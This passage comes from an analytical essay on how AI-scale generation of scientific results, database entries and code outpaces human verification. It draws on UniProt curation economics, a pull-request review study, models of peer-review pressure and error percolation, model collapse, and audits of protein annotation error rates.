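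At $219 each, UniProt's 8,000 to 10,000 papers a year would cost about $2 million. UniProt as a whole costs much more. A summary linked by UniProt (2025) puts the benefits to users at up to 39 times the operating costs, and the highest estimate of those benefits is €565 million a year, which implies annual costs of about €14.5 million. Dividing that by the 2,287 new reviewed entries gives about €6,300 per entry. This is far above the true cost of a review, because the same money pays for servers, software, annotation rules and updates to old entries.

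Reading one article for each of the 140.6 million unreviewed entries would cost about $31 billion at Karp's price, if the articles existed. That is roughly two thousand times UniProt's yearly costs, so nobody is going to pay to review every entry individually. But tripling the number of papers that curators read would add perhaps $4 million a year at the same price. The estimated benefits, between €3,513 and €5,475 a year for each user, would easily justify that, even if users overstate the time they save by half.

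Funding has nevertheless become less secure. Wood and colleagues describe curated databases as chronically underfunded, and in 2025 and 2026 at least one major database lost money it depended on. FlyBase, which collects research on fruit fly genes, is setting up subscriptions to cover the loss of US federal funding for its British site, according to the International Society for Biocuration's *2026 Excellence in Biocuration Advanced Career Award Recipient*. The curator organising the subscriptions also works with UniProt and several other databases, so losing curators at FlyBase could reduce checking elsewhere. UniProt itself relies on funding from NIH, EMBL (the European laboratory that includes EMBL-EBI) and the Swiss government.

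Even if funding held steady, verification capacity would stay roughly flat while the number of sequences kept rising. The effects of a funding cut can outlast the cut itself, because a database can't easily replace the curators it lets go. A curator needs years of laboratory experience and then has to learn the vocabularies.

### Structures, crystals and manuscripts

Predicted protein structures outnumber experimentally determined ones by about a thousand to one. The AlphaFold database passed 200 million predictions in 2022, while the Protein Data Bank, the worldwide archive of experimental structures, reached 200,000 in early 2023. The archive often has many structures of the same protein, so the gap in distinct proteins is wider. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists the number of different UniProt entries in each year's new structures, starting in 1976.

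Similarity between proteins makes the gap less alarming, as it does for UniProt. Related proteins usually fold in similar ways, so one measured structure is evidence about many predictions.

The best-known comparison for crystals comes from Google DeepMind's GNoME project, whose researchers reported 2.2 million predicted crystals in 2023, including about 381,000 that they calculated to be the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable ones, about one in 500. Nobody has tried to make most of the others. Crystals are harder to check in bulk than proteins because making one compound gives little evidence about whether a chemist could make another with different elements.

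Manuscripts are different because the people who write them can also check them. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received about 21,600 papers in 2025, up from about 9,500 in 2020. If each paper gets four reviews, each of the conference's roughly 20,500 reviewers has to write about four, which is a tolerable load. A conference can keep this ratio stable by recruiting authors as reviewers, so verification pressure, measured in reviews, hardly rises. However, the average reviewer's experience and the time spent on each paper may fall, which this measure doesn't capture.

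Preprint servers check much less. arXiv received a record of about 24,000 submissions in October 2024. Its moderators, about 200 volunteers, check whether a manuscript is on topic and meets basic scholarly standards, but not whether it is correct.

It is uncertain how much of the growth comes from AI. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, used a text detector to identify authors who had started writing with language models. These authors then posted about a third more papers on arXiv than comparable authors, and over 50% more on bioRxiv and on SSRN, a server for the social sciences. Authors who were about to become more productive anyway may have been quicker to try the tools, which could explain some of the difference.

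If one author in five used a language model and each of them wrote a third more papers, the total would rise by only about 7%. NeurIPS submissions more than doubled in five years, so most of that growth probably came from more people entering the field. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that, among manuscripts written with AI, fluent, complex writing was no longer a sign of a good paper. Reviewers and moderators who used style to decide which papers to read closely have therefore lost a quick way to screen them, which could matter more than the extra volume.

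### What happened when a software company doubled its output

Databases rarely record how thoroughly someone checked an entry. Software companies keep such records because programmers submit each change as a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues can comment on and approve before it joins the shared code. Researchers can use these records to see how reviewers respond when their workload suddenly rises.

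He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double developers' output within a year. The records covered 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025 the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

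He and colleagues don't credit AI with the entire increase. They compared each developer before and after starting to use AI tools, relative to colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave much smaller gains that were not clearly distinguishable from zero, though those methods tend to understate an effect that builds up with use. For the reviewers, the cause made no difference, since they had to deal with all of it:

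| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests where a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged into the code | 91% | 85% |

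There was 3.1 times as much work and 1.5 times as many reviewers, so verification pressure, the amount of work per reviewer, roughly doubled. People reviewed more in total, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra work seems to have received a quick approval, an AI review or both. If the percentages share the early-2025 baseline, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

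Quality did not visibly decline. The merge rate fell slightly, and so did the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They point out that the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and that none of these measures captures outages, undiscovered faults or code that becomes hard to maintain.

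This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, but less detailed studies of public code suggest a similar shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects, where 17% of pull requests eventually showed traces of AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and the rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after an adjustment for how much each contributor submitted, so it may come from a few very active people. For contributors the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people running many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% before such agents were in use to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

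*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. About two thirds came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing, and projects approved their work faster and with less scrutiny than core members' work. One would expect the opposite if reviewers focused on the changes most likely to contain mistakes.

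Software is an imperfect comparison for scientific databases, mainly because much of its checking is automatic. A typical company runs thousands of tests on a change before anyone approves it, and a faulty change that gets through may crash a program or annoy a customer within days. Programmers can then look up which change caused the problem and undo it. A wrong function in UniProt causes no visible failure when a biologist reads it, and the yeast enzyme DAL3 kept its wrong number for about twenty years.

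So the steady merge and revert rates offer little reassurance about databases, which have nothing comparable to a test suite to catch errors the reviewer misses. The change in the reviewers' behaviour is more likely to carry over, because it came from limited time and attention, which curators and referees share. If a database doubled the number of entries each curator had to approve, curators would probably still approve them on time but read less of each one.

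## Mathematical models of scarce verification and spreading errors

UniProt's curators and the software company's reviewers have both fallen behind the work that reaches them. Such counts can't show whether verification has to fall behind, or how much harm results when it does. Several researchers have built mathematical models of the problem. The models are simple and nobody has measured most of their inputs, so they are more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for predicting error rates.

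### Cheap production and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI agents do a large part of the work. They give each task two costs:

- cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

A task's difficulty here is roughly the number of things someone would have to measure to solve it. Doubling the available computing power halves the cost of automating a task but does not change the cost of verifying it. Companies automate a task once an agent is cheaper than a person, but they pay for a check only if it costs less than they are willing to spend on safety. As computing power grows, more tasks become cheap enough to automate but remain too expensive to verify.

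Hiring more experienced experts may not make checks cheaper. Suppose, for example, that an expert with twice the experience needs half the time for a check. If hourly wages rise in proportion to experience to the power 1.2, that expert charges 2.3 times as much per hour, so the check costs about 15% more. Catalini and colleagues also expect experts to become scarcer, because juniors learn by doing the routine work that AI takes over.

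These are assumptions about how costs behave, and the formula for the cost to verify fits databases rather badly. It includes the whole wait until the truth comes out, on the grounds that whoever approved the result is responsible for it until then. That makes sense for a venture capitalist, one of the paper's examples. But the wrong number on the yeast enzyme DAL3 lasted about twenty years without any curator being liable for it, and a fairly simple laboratory test settled the matter. People can often pay for a test to learn the truth early, and the cost to verify is then just the price of that test.

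Catalini and colleagues list protein folding alongside mathematical proofs as work that is much easier to check than to do. This is true of formal proofs, but protein structures seem to be harder to check than to predict, since AlphaFold can predict a structure with very little effort while measuring one takes laboratory work.

Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that producing a plausible paper used to take expertise, labour and time. This discouraged people who had nothing sound to report, so peer review only had to filter the papers that remained. AI has removed much of the effort of producing a paper without reducing the effort of checking one by a similar amount.

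Suppose, for illustration, that 100 researchers have sound results and will publish them whatever the effort. Another 100 have unsound results, and only 10 of them would write a paper if it took three months. About 9% of papers are then unsound. If a paper takes an afternoon, all 200 researchers write one and half of the papers are unsound, although the research itself is no worse. Reviewers who catch the same proportion of unsound papers as before will let through ten times as many.

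This depends on the effort of writing a paper having put off careless authors more than careful ones. That is plausible, but the effort must also have kept out some good work by people with little time or poor English, and Ma doesn't estimate how strong the filter was. Ma reports that in October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring survey articles to pass peer review first, because AI had made papers without new results so quick to write. Ma also cites a report that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. Both suggest that moderators and reviewers are overloaded, but neither shows that the average paper has become less reliable.

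Protein databases lost this filter much earlier. Software was naming TrEMBL entries with almost no effort per entry long before anyone used a language model for it, so easy generation changes less for UniProt than for a preprint server.

### Whether AI can make checking cheaper too

AI can check results as well as produce them. If it multiplies output by ten and cuts the cost of each check to a tenth, verification pressure stays the same. The economic argument therefore holds only if checking improves more slowly than production, even if checking is expensive.

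Ma doubts that better AI will be enough. Paper mills and careless authors don't have to use the most reliable models, so improving those models won't stop them. Better models also let one person produce many more papers, while a checker still has to work through each one. This second argument is weak where software can do the whole check, because a computer can check a thousand formal proofs as easily as another computer can generate them. It is stronger for checks that need an expert or a laboratory. Ma adds that in recent tests AI systems found far too few of the serious errors in manuscripts to serve as a filter.

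Catalini and colleagues think better tools for human experts could help close the gap, but they are wary of using AI to check AI because the two systems may make the same mistakes. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports that they call the practice a "tempting shortcut" and that Catalini thinks it creates false confidence.

A second model can catch far fewer errors when it shares blind spots with the first. Suppose a model gets 10% of protein names wrong, and a second model misses one wrong name in ten. If the misses are independent of what caused the errors, 1% of all names remain wrong after the check. But if half of the errors come from shared blind spots, the second model misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so 5.5% of all names remain wrong. The check costs the same in both cases, and the database looks equally well checked. Catalini and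 colleagues assume that this overlap in blind spots is large, but they don't measure it. Developers can reduce it by using a different kind of evidence for the check, as ProtNLM's developers did when they compared predicted shapes with measured ones.

### How scarce checking weakens the link between scores and truth

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, work out what happens to peer review when reviewers can check only some of the papers. They write verification pressure as

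L = R × C / B

where R is the number of claims that arrive in a period, C is the effective cost of checking one, and B is how much checking the community can do in that period. The effective cost is the price of the evidence divided by how decisive it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulation that costs one hour but is only a tenth as decisive as a proper test therefore has an effective cost of ten hours.

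When L is above 1, You and colleagues assume that reviewers check a random share of the claims:

q = min(1, 1/L)

Each paper has a true value, T. A paper that reviewers check gets a score equal to T. Reviewers score the others using proxies, which are easily seen signs of quality such as a benchmark result or polished writing. These scores equal T plus an error, which You et al. assume is zero on average and unrelated to T. The ratio r is the variance of this error divided by the variance of T. When r is 1, the errors vary as much as the true values do.

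You and colleagues then write the score as S = T + (1−q) × error. Since the error is unrelated to T, the covariance of S and T is just the variance of T, and the variance of S is the variance of T times 1 + (1−q)²r. The correlation between score and truth follows:

correlation = (1 + (1−q)²r)^(−1/2)

With r = 1, this gives 0.78 at L = 5 and 0.71 at L = 50.

There is a mistake in the step that produces the square. Writing the score as T + (1−q) × error gives every paper a diluted error, as if reviewers had checked the same fraction of each one. But in the description, reviewers either check a paper or they don't, so a share 1−q of the papers get the full error and the others get none. The errors then add (1−q)r to the relative variance of the scores, and the factor in the formula should be (1−q), which makes the correlation lower:

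| Pressure L | Share checked q | r = 1, published formula | r = 1, corrected | r = 10, published formula | r = 10, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The correction makes little difference when reviewers check almost no papers, but it matters when they need to reach a target correlation. To keep the correlation at 0.9 with r = 1, reviewers must check 52% of papers according to the published formula and 77% according to the corrected one.

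In both versions, raising L from 5 to 50 does little additional damage, because four fifths of the papers are already unchecked at L = 5. An AI tool that cut the work of each check tenfold would lower L from 50 to 5 but raise the corrected correlation only from 0.71 to 0.75. Most of the benefit comes when reviewers can check nearly everything.

The quality of the proxies matters much more at high pressure. At UniProt, where the pressure for entries is in the tens of thousands, q is practically zero. The correlation is then about 1/√(1+r) and depends almost entirely on how good the automatic annotations are.

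You et al. give two reasons why r may rise. First, the real differences between papers shrink as a field matures. If their standard deviation halves while the proxy error stays the same, r goes from 1 to 4, and the corrected correlation at L = 5 drops from 0.75 to 0.49. Second, authors may run many versions of an experiment and report the best. They model the gains from these attempts with a distribution in which a few gains are very large. With its shape parameter set to 3, the typical best gain from 100 attempts is about four times the typical gain from a single attempt, even if none of that gain would appear in a rerun.

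The same model implies that the highest scores are the most inflated. You et al. show this for citation counts, assuming that both true value and error follow a bell curve. A paper's expected true value, measured from the average, is then its citation score, also measured from the average, times the square of the correlation between score and true value. At a correlation of 0.71, about half of a highly cited paper's lead over the average is noise. If database scores behave similarly, researchers who reuse only the top-scoring entries should expect those entries to be worse than their scores suggest.

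You and colleagues conclude that AI should produce evidence for reviewers instead of imitating their scores. Suppose a paper reports a gain of half a percentage point on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. An AI system trained to write like a reviewer might praise the gain, but the praise would leave q unchanged. A system that reruns the experiment with different random seeds can test whether the gain is real.

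You and colleagues accept that the model leaves out a good deal. Program committees don't choose papers to check at random, and a single number can't capture everything that makes a paper valuable. You and colleagues also say that finding a field that keeps a high correlation despite high pressure and noisy proxies would count against the model. Nobody has measured all three in a real field, although they suggest estimating r by rerunning a sample of published experiments and comparing the results with the originals.

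### When authors stop investing in correctness

So far the authors behave the same however little the reviewers check. You and colleagues also model an author who divides one unit of effort between making a paper correct and making it look good. If e is the share that goes into correctness, the author's payoff is

f(e) + (1−q) × γ × (1−e)

Here f(e) is the reward for correct work, which rises with effort but with diminishing returns, and γ is the return on cosmetic effort when nobody checks. The author adds effort to correctness until its marginal return, f′(e), falls to (1−q)γ. If (1−q)γ is at least f′(0), even the first bit of effort on correctness returns no more than cosmetic work, so the author puts no effort into correctness.

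For example, let f(e) = 2e − e², so f′(0) = 2. With γ = 1.5, an author puts all their effort into correctness if reviewers check every paper, 40% if they check 20% of papers, and about 27% if they check 2%. With γ = 2.5, the author puts no effort into correctness if reviewers check 20% of papers or fewer.

This condition doesn't include the current correlation between scores and truth. You et al. infer that a prestigious conference could be close to collapse while its past decisions still look sound. That follows from the model, and it is a good reason not to judge a conference only by its record.

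The claim that collapse is a "mathematical inevitability" if verification capacity stays fixed while the number of claims and the ease of faking quality grow exponentially is too strong. More claims alone can't cause collapse, because with γ = 1.5 in the example, authors still put a quarter of their effort into correctness even if reviewers check nothing. Collapse requires γ to rise above f′(0), and nobody has measured either. It may never happen if the first hours spent on correctness are extremely valuable to authors because a paper with no real content is worthless to them.

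The payoff also has no penalty for getting caught. You et al. suggest adding one through random audits after acceptance, though their effect depends on how often they happen. With γ = 2.5 and audits of 2% of papers, the penalty would have to exceed 22.5 units, nine times the most authors could gain from cosmetic work, to make them invest in correctness again. Losing a career might be a large enough penalty, but a published correction probably isn't.

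All this applies to people who gain from a high score. Software that names proteins has no such incentive, so its errors spread for a different reason.

### How errors build up when entries copy each other

A wrong annotation can be copied into the next database entry, but the peer-review model doesn't include errors spreading from one paper to the next. Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2002), in *Modeling the percolation of annotation errors in a database of protein sequences*, developed a probabilistic framework for how errors spread through copying and applied it to a simple model of a database. In *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, they later extended the framework to databases arranged in levels and compared the quality at each level.

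Kunin and Ouzounis (2005), in *Clustering the annotation space of proteins*, cite an analysis suggesting that errors may spread at an exponential rate as databases grow. This is probably the 2002 model, which Ouzounis helped to develop. Exponential growth in the number of errors doesn't necessarily make a database less reliable, because what matters to a user is the share of entries that are wrong. If a database doubles every two years and 5% of its entries are always wrong, the number of wrong entries also doubles every two years, but the database remains equally reliable.

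Kunin and Ouzounis also found a real case among Swiss-Prot's reviewed entries. A small cow protein, first described as subunit M9.2 of a molecular pump, was listed as "subunit H", the name of a different part of the pump. The matching human and worm entries had the same wrong name. The worm protein is only 96 amino acids long, while true H subunits have more than 400, and the worm already had two of those. Kunin and Ouzounis noticed the error by looking for proteins with similar descriptions but unrelated sequences, a check that software can run on a whole database. They otherwise found Swiss-Prot's annotations very consistent.

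A simple calculation shows how copying can raise the share of wrong entries. It is an illustration and doesn't come from Gilks and colleagues or any other published model. Suppose every new entry copies its annotation from a randomly chosen older one. A copy of a wrong entry is always wrong, and a copy of a correct entry is wrong with probability m, perhaps because the two proteins have different functions. Curators check a random share q of new entries as they arrive and correct every error they find.

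If a share w of the stored entries is wrong, a new entry is wrong before checking with probability w + (1−w)m. Checking multiplies this by 1−q. In the long run the new entries have the same share of errors as the stored ones, so w = (1−q)(w + (1−w)m), which gives

w = (1−q)m / (1 − (1−q)(1−m))

With m = 0.05, the results depend heavily on what entries are allowed to copy:

| Situation | q = 0.2 | q = 0.02 |
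|---|---|---|
| Copy any entry, long run | 17% | 71% |
| Copy any entry, long run, but checks find only half the errors | 31% | 83% |
| Copy any entry, after 350-fold growth from an error-free start | 13% | 24% |
| Copy only correct entries | 4% | 4.9% |

When m and q are both small, the long-run share of wrong entries is roughly m/(m+q), so it depends on how often new errors appear relative to checks. Extra checking therefore helps far more than in the peer-review model, where raising the share of papers checked from 2% to 20% barely improved the scores. In this model, the same increase cuts the long-run share of wrong entries from 71% to 17%, because each correction also keeps later entries from copying the mistake.

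Restricting what entries can copy helps even more. Nobody knows which entries are correct, but curators in this example never miss an error, so copying only checked entries gives the same 4% and 4.9%. To enforce this restriction, a database would need only a reliable label showing which entries have been checked. UniProt's annotation rules come fairly close because they start from experiments, but ProtNLM also learned from unreviewed names.

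The share of wrong entries can take a very long time to approach its long-run level, because new entries copy from the whole database, including early entries that are mostly right. At q = 0.02, a database that starts with no errors would have to grow about 23,000-fold to get halfway to the long-run share of 71%. After 350-fold growth, which matches UniProt's ratio of unreviewed to reviewed entries, 24% of entries would be wrong. With no checking, 25% would be wrong at that point, although in the long run every entry would be wrong.

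None of these figures is an estimate for UniProt. The 5% is arbitrary, and several other assumptions could change the results a lot:

- Real software doesn't pick a random source. It looks for a similar sequence, and chains of copies may be short. If the original is right and each copy adds a 5% risk, about 5% of first copies are wrong, but so are about 40% of tenth-generation copies.
- An error that gets past the check stays forever. Later corrections would lower the share, particularly if provenance records let curators find the copies.
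- Curators check at random. If they could pick entries that are twice as likely as average to be wrong, the long-run share at q = 0.02 would fall from 71% to about 55%.
- Copies go wrong independently of each other. When the mistake is in an annotation rule, the average error rate may be no higher, but whole protein families will be wrong together.

### Models trained on their own output

Training a model on a database is also a kind of copying, but the model learns from many entries at once. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models get worse when each generation learns from the output of the one before, an effect they called model collapse. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. Later generations lost the less common content and eventually produced repetitive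 nonsense.

Rare cases can disappear by chance. If one protein in a thousand has a certain function, a random sample of 1,000 proteins misses it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on that sample has no examples of the function, and if the next model is trained only on the first one's output, the function is probably lost permanently. Variety in general also shrinks. If each generation estimates the variance of some quantity from 100 samples by maximum likelihood, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, and about 37% of it is left after 100 generations.

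The strongest form of this result required developers to discard the original data at every step, which they have little reason to do. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, the decline was much smaller when each generation kept a tenth of the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, tested the more realistic case in which each new batch of generated data is added to the existing data. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows steadily with the number of generations if new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial level if the data accumulate. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its contribution shrinks as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a series that sums to π²/6, or about 1.64. Their experiments with language models and other generators also showed no collapse when they kept the earlier data.

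Keeping real data doesn't remove every problem. In a theoretical study, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even one generated example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, if the generated examples come from a somewhat different distribution than the real ones. Feng and colleagues showed that selecting generated examples with a checker can prevent collapse, even if the checker makes mistakes.

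Databases like UniProt keep their old entries, so the original form of model collapse is unlikely there. But the proof of the 1.64 limit relies on random errors, which largely cancel out when a model averages over many examples. A wrong name that software has copied to thousands of related proteins doesn't cancel out, because the copies all agree. Reviewed entries are only about 0.3% of UniProt, so the most trustworthy data could easily have little influence on training unless developers give them extra weight. Developers can at least leave out ProtNLM's names when they train its successor, because the evidence tags identify them.

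### Will the gap grow 30,000-fold?

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) suggests that the verification gap, the distance between scientific output and the ability to check it, could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. The calculation starts from measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, of how long a task an AI agent can complete half of the time. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. It has doubled every seven months, or every four months more recently. Five years contain about eight and a half doublings at the slower rate and 15 at the faster one. Mo rounds the resulting growth to 2⁸ and 2¹⁵ and assumes that human capacity for checking stays the same.

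Task length doesn't measure the number of findings. An agent that moves from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks may produce one long analysis where it used to produce several short ones. The number of results that reach a database depends on how many agents people run, what the agents cost, how often they succeed and what the database accepts.

Mo's calculation would hold if the number of results stayed the same and the time to check each one grew in proportion to the length of the task. In You and colleagues' formula, C would then rise by the full factor of 250 to 30,000 while R and B stayed constant. That could be partly true for a long analysis that someone has to retrace step by step. It is clearly wrong for a formal proof, which software can check quickly however long it took to find, and for a protein name, which is no harder to check when a more capable agent suggests it.

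The trend may not last that long. In May 2026, METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Fifteen more doublings from 16 hours would mean tasks that take a person about 260 working years. Mo presents the range as a simple extrapolation and makes the much safer claim that the imbalance would be stark even if progress slowed considerably.

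Human capacity isn't fixed either. The software company that doubled its developers' output also had 50% more reviewers, yet the work per reviewer still roughly doubled in about 14 months. At that rate, it would grow about 20-fold in five years. A single company that was pushing hard for more output is a poor basis for a forecast about science, but this figure is at least based on work per reviewer, which is what Mo's gap is supposed to describe.

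## Error rates found by database audits

Researchers can directly measure at least one input to these models, the share of stored results that are wrong. In an audit, they choose a sample of entries, set a standard for correctness, and count the entries that fail it. The measured error rate can depend heavily on both the sample and the standard.

Suppose 90% of the entries in a database describe proteins that are easy to annotate, and 2% of those are wrong. The other 10% describe difficult proteins, and 40% of those are wrong. A random sample would put the error rate at about 6%, but an audit of only the difficult proteins would put it at 40%, however many entries it covered. Auditors often can't sample at random, because they need proteins whose function is already known from experiments.

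The auditor's standard affects the error rate because an annotation can be partly right. An EC number has four parts, which run from the general type of reaction to the exact one. If software labels an enzyme 2.7.1.92 when it acts on a different sugar, only the last part may be wrong. The entry then counts as an error only if the auditor requires all four parts to match.

Early auditors compared the annotations that separate groups had given to the same small genomes. This work suggested that at least 8% of functional annotations were wrong, or as many as 37% under a different definition of function (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009, *Annotation Error in Public Databases*). Such comparisons give only a minimum, because they can't reveal a mistake that both groups made.

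### Thirty-seven enzyme families in four databases

Schnoes and colleagues used experiments as their standard instead. They chose 37 enzyme families whose reactions researchers had worked out in detail, and nearly all the families had at least one crystal structure. The families belong to six superfamilies. Proteins in a superfamily are related and share some chemistry, but its families carry out different reactions.

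In February 2006 they downloaded Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL, GenBank's "non-redundant" protein collection (NR) and the proteins in KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways. A keyword search, followed by manual cleaning, left 7,255 sequences labelled with one of the 37 functions. Each sequence then had to pass four tests:

1. It resembles the right superfamily.
2. It resembles the particular family named in its label.
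3. It has the amino acids that the reaction needs.
4. It matches the family's statistical profile at least as well as the weakest match among the known members.

A sequence that failed any test counted as wrong. The fourth test is strict, since a genuine member would fail it if it were more unusual than any known member. When Schnoes and colleagues tried two looser cutoffs on NR, the error rates fell somewhat, but in most families most of the rejected sequences still failed. The team excluded labels with terms such as "-like" or "family", which don't specify an exact reaction. They ignored qualifiers such as "putative", so "putative mandelate racemase" was treated the same as "mandelate racemase".

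The three databases that relied mainly on software, NR, TrEMBL and KEGG, had similar error rates in five of the six superfamilies. The crotonase superfamily was the exception, with 12% of labels wrong in NR, 32% in TrEMBL and 46% in KEGG. In the enolase superfamily, 24% were wrong in NR and 22% in both TrEMBL and KEGG. Terpene cyclases had the fewest errors, with 5% in NR, 8% in TrEMBL and 3% in KEGG. The haloacid dehalogenases had the highest average error rate, at just over 60%. In ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels were wrong in at least one database.

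Swiss-Prot had far lower error rates, averaging at or very near zero in four superfamilies and 4% for the terpene cyclases, though a few individual families had high rates. One of its errors, also found in NR, was labelling a soybean protein as glyoxalase I, an enzyme that helps cells dispose of a toxic by-product. A laboratory had already shown that the protein was a different enzyme, glutathione transferase, and that another soybean gene coded for the real glyoxalase I.

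About 85% of the errors in NR were overpredictions, labels more specific than the evidence supported. One entry called a protein "mandelate racemase", although its sequence fitted the fuconate dehydratases, a different family in the same superfamily. A label naming only the superfamily would have been right. Eleven very similar proteins were also labelled "mandelate racemase", so software had probably copied the label.

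The error rate depends heavily on the standard used. About 40% of the sequences that researchers deposited in 2005 had wrong labels. If Schnoes and colleagues had required only the right superfamily, the rate would have been at most 6%, assuming the mix of errors was the same that year. The stricter standard is still more useful to a biologist who wants to know which reaction an enzyme carries out.

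Published experiments contradicted only six of the 1,155 verdicts of "wrong" in NR and Swiss-Prot. Other groups later characterised 27 more proteins from the chosen families, and the four tests had classified 26 of them correctly. The main weakness is that Schnoes and colleagues selected superfamilies in which similar proteins carry out different reactions, which makes annotation transfer unusually risky. They warn against applying their percentages to whole databases.

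Schnoes and colleagues also sorted the NR sequences by year of deposit. Almost none of those from 1993 had wrong labels, compared with 40% of those from 2005. The rise is consistent with new entries copying old mistakes, and the similarity maps support this explanation, because clusters of wrong labels often grew around a single early one. But the kind of sequence probably changed too. In 1993 many depositors had studied the enzyme they were sequencing, whereas by 2005 most sequences came from genome projects. NR didn't record where each label came from, so the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

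In a random sample of 111 of the 1,112 wrong NR entries, 96% still had the same functional label when checked later, and only three had a corrected one.

These percentages describe databases as they were in 2006. UniProt has since extended its annotation rules, added ProtNLM and removed many redundant proteins, so 22% and 60% are not reliable estimates of TrEMBL's current error rate. The finding that seems most likely to still hold is that entries examined by experts are much more reliable than the rest.

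### Why curated annotations can look much worse

Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) estimated in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* that 28–30% of curated Gene Ontology annotations were wrong. The estimated error rate was 49% for annotations that curators had inferred from similar sequences and 13–18% for the others.

Jones and colleagues estimated the error rate without judging any individual annotation. They took pairs of similar proteins and measured what share of one protein's terms also appeared on the other. Some differences reflect real biology and others are mistakes. To separate them, Jones and colleagues added errors to between 2% and 40% of the annotations and recorded how quickly the agreement fell. They then estimated how high the agreement would be with no errors and extended the trend back to that level to find the original error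 rate.

For the annotations inferred from similarity, the fitted line was

agreement = 0.305 − 0.282 × share of annotations corrupted

They put perfect agreement at 0.442. The error rate is then (0.442 − 0.305) ÷ 0.282, or 49%.

The result depends heavily on 0.442 being the value for perfect agreement. If that value were 0.40, the same line would give 34%. Jones and colleagues estimated the value in two ways and got almost identical results, but both methods rest on rough assumptions. The first assumes that two proteins that share any term should share all of them, so a term that nobody had yet added to one protein counts as an error. The second assumes that UniProt's own annotations contain no errors.

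Extending the line back also seems to overestimate the error rate. Suppose half of a database's annotations are wrong and agreement would be 0.8 if none were, so the actual agreement is 0.4. Half of the added errors fall on annotations that are already wrong, so they don't lower agreement further. Agreement therefore falls only half as fast as it would in a database without errors, and extending the line back to 0.8 gives an error rate of 100% instead of 50%. Correcting for this lowers the 49% estimate to about 33%, the 13–18% estimate to about 12–15%, and the overall estimate to a little over 20%.

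Even the corrected figures are much higher than those Schnoes and colleagues found in Swiss-Prot, but the two audits measured different things. Jones and colleagues accepted only exact matches between Gene Ontology terms, which also cover the process a protein takes part in and its location in the cell. Their audit included proteins of every kind from many contributing groups, whereas Schnoes and colleagues looked at the reactions of unusually well-studied enzymes.

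Jones and colleagues considered their overall rate reasonably low, partly because of earlier results. Studies of names in bacterial genomes had put the error rate at 6.8–8%, but each had counted only one kind of error. In a 2005 study of five types of annotation in Swiss-Prot, Artamonova and colleagues had reported a rate of 33–43%. They mined the database for statistical patterns, which tends to draw attention to entries that break a pattern. If the rate applies to those entries, it is a poor guide to the error rate in Swiss-Prot as a whole.

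The 2007 audit's comparison between two groups of annotations is more reliable than its absolute error rates, because both rates were estimated with the same method. Annotations that curators had inferred from similar sequences were wrong roughly two to four times as often as the others, with or without the correction. Jones and colleagues advised curators to trace any chain of such inferences back to an annotation with independent evidence, and to avoid copying from an entry that was itself a copy.

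### An expert recognises a wrong prediction

A newer audit examined the output of a single AI system, DeepECtransformer, which predicts EC numbers from protein sequences. *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* introduced the model in 2023. Its developers applied it to *E. coli* proteins that they treated as having no known function and published more than 450 predictions.

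They also tested three of the proteins in the laboratory. They started with 295 proteins that only the new model could give a full EC number, kept the 179 that should dissolve well enough to work with, and picked three at random. All three showed the predicted activity in a test tube. One, YgfF, was about as active as a known enzyme of the same kind.

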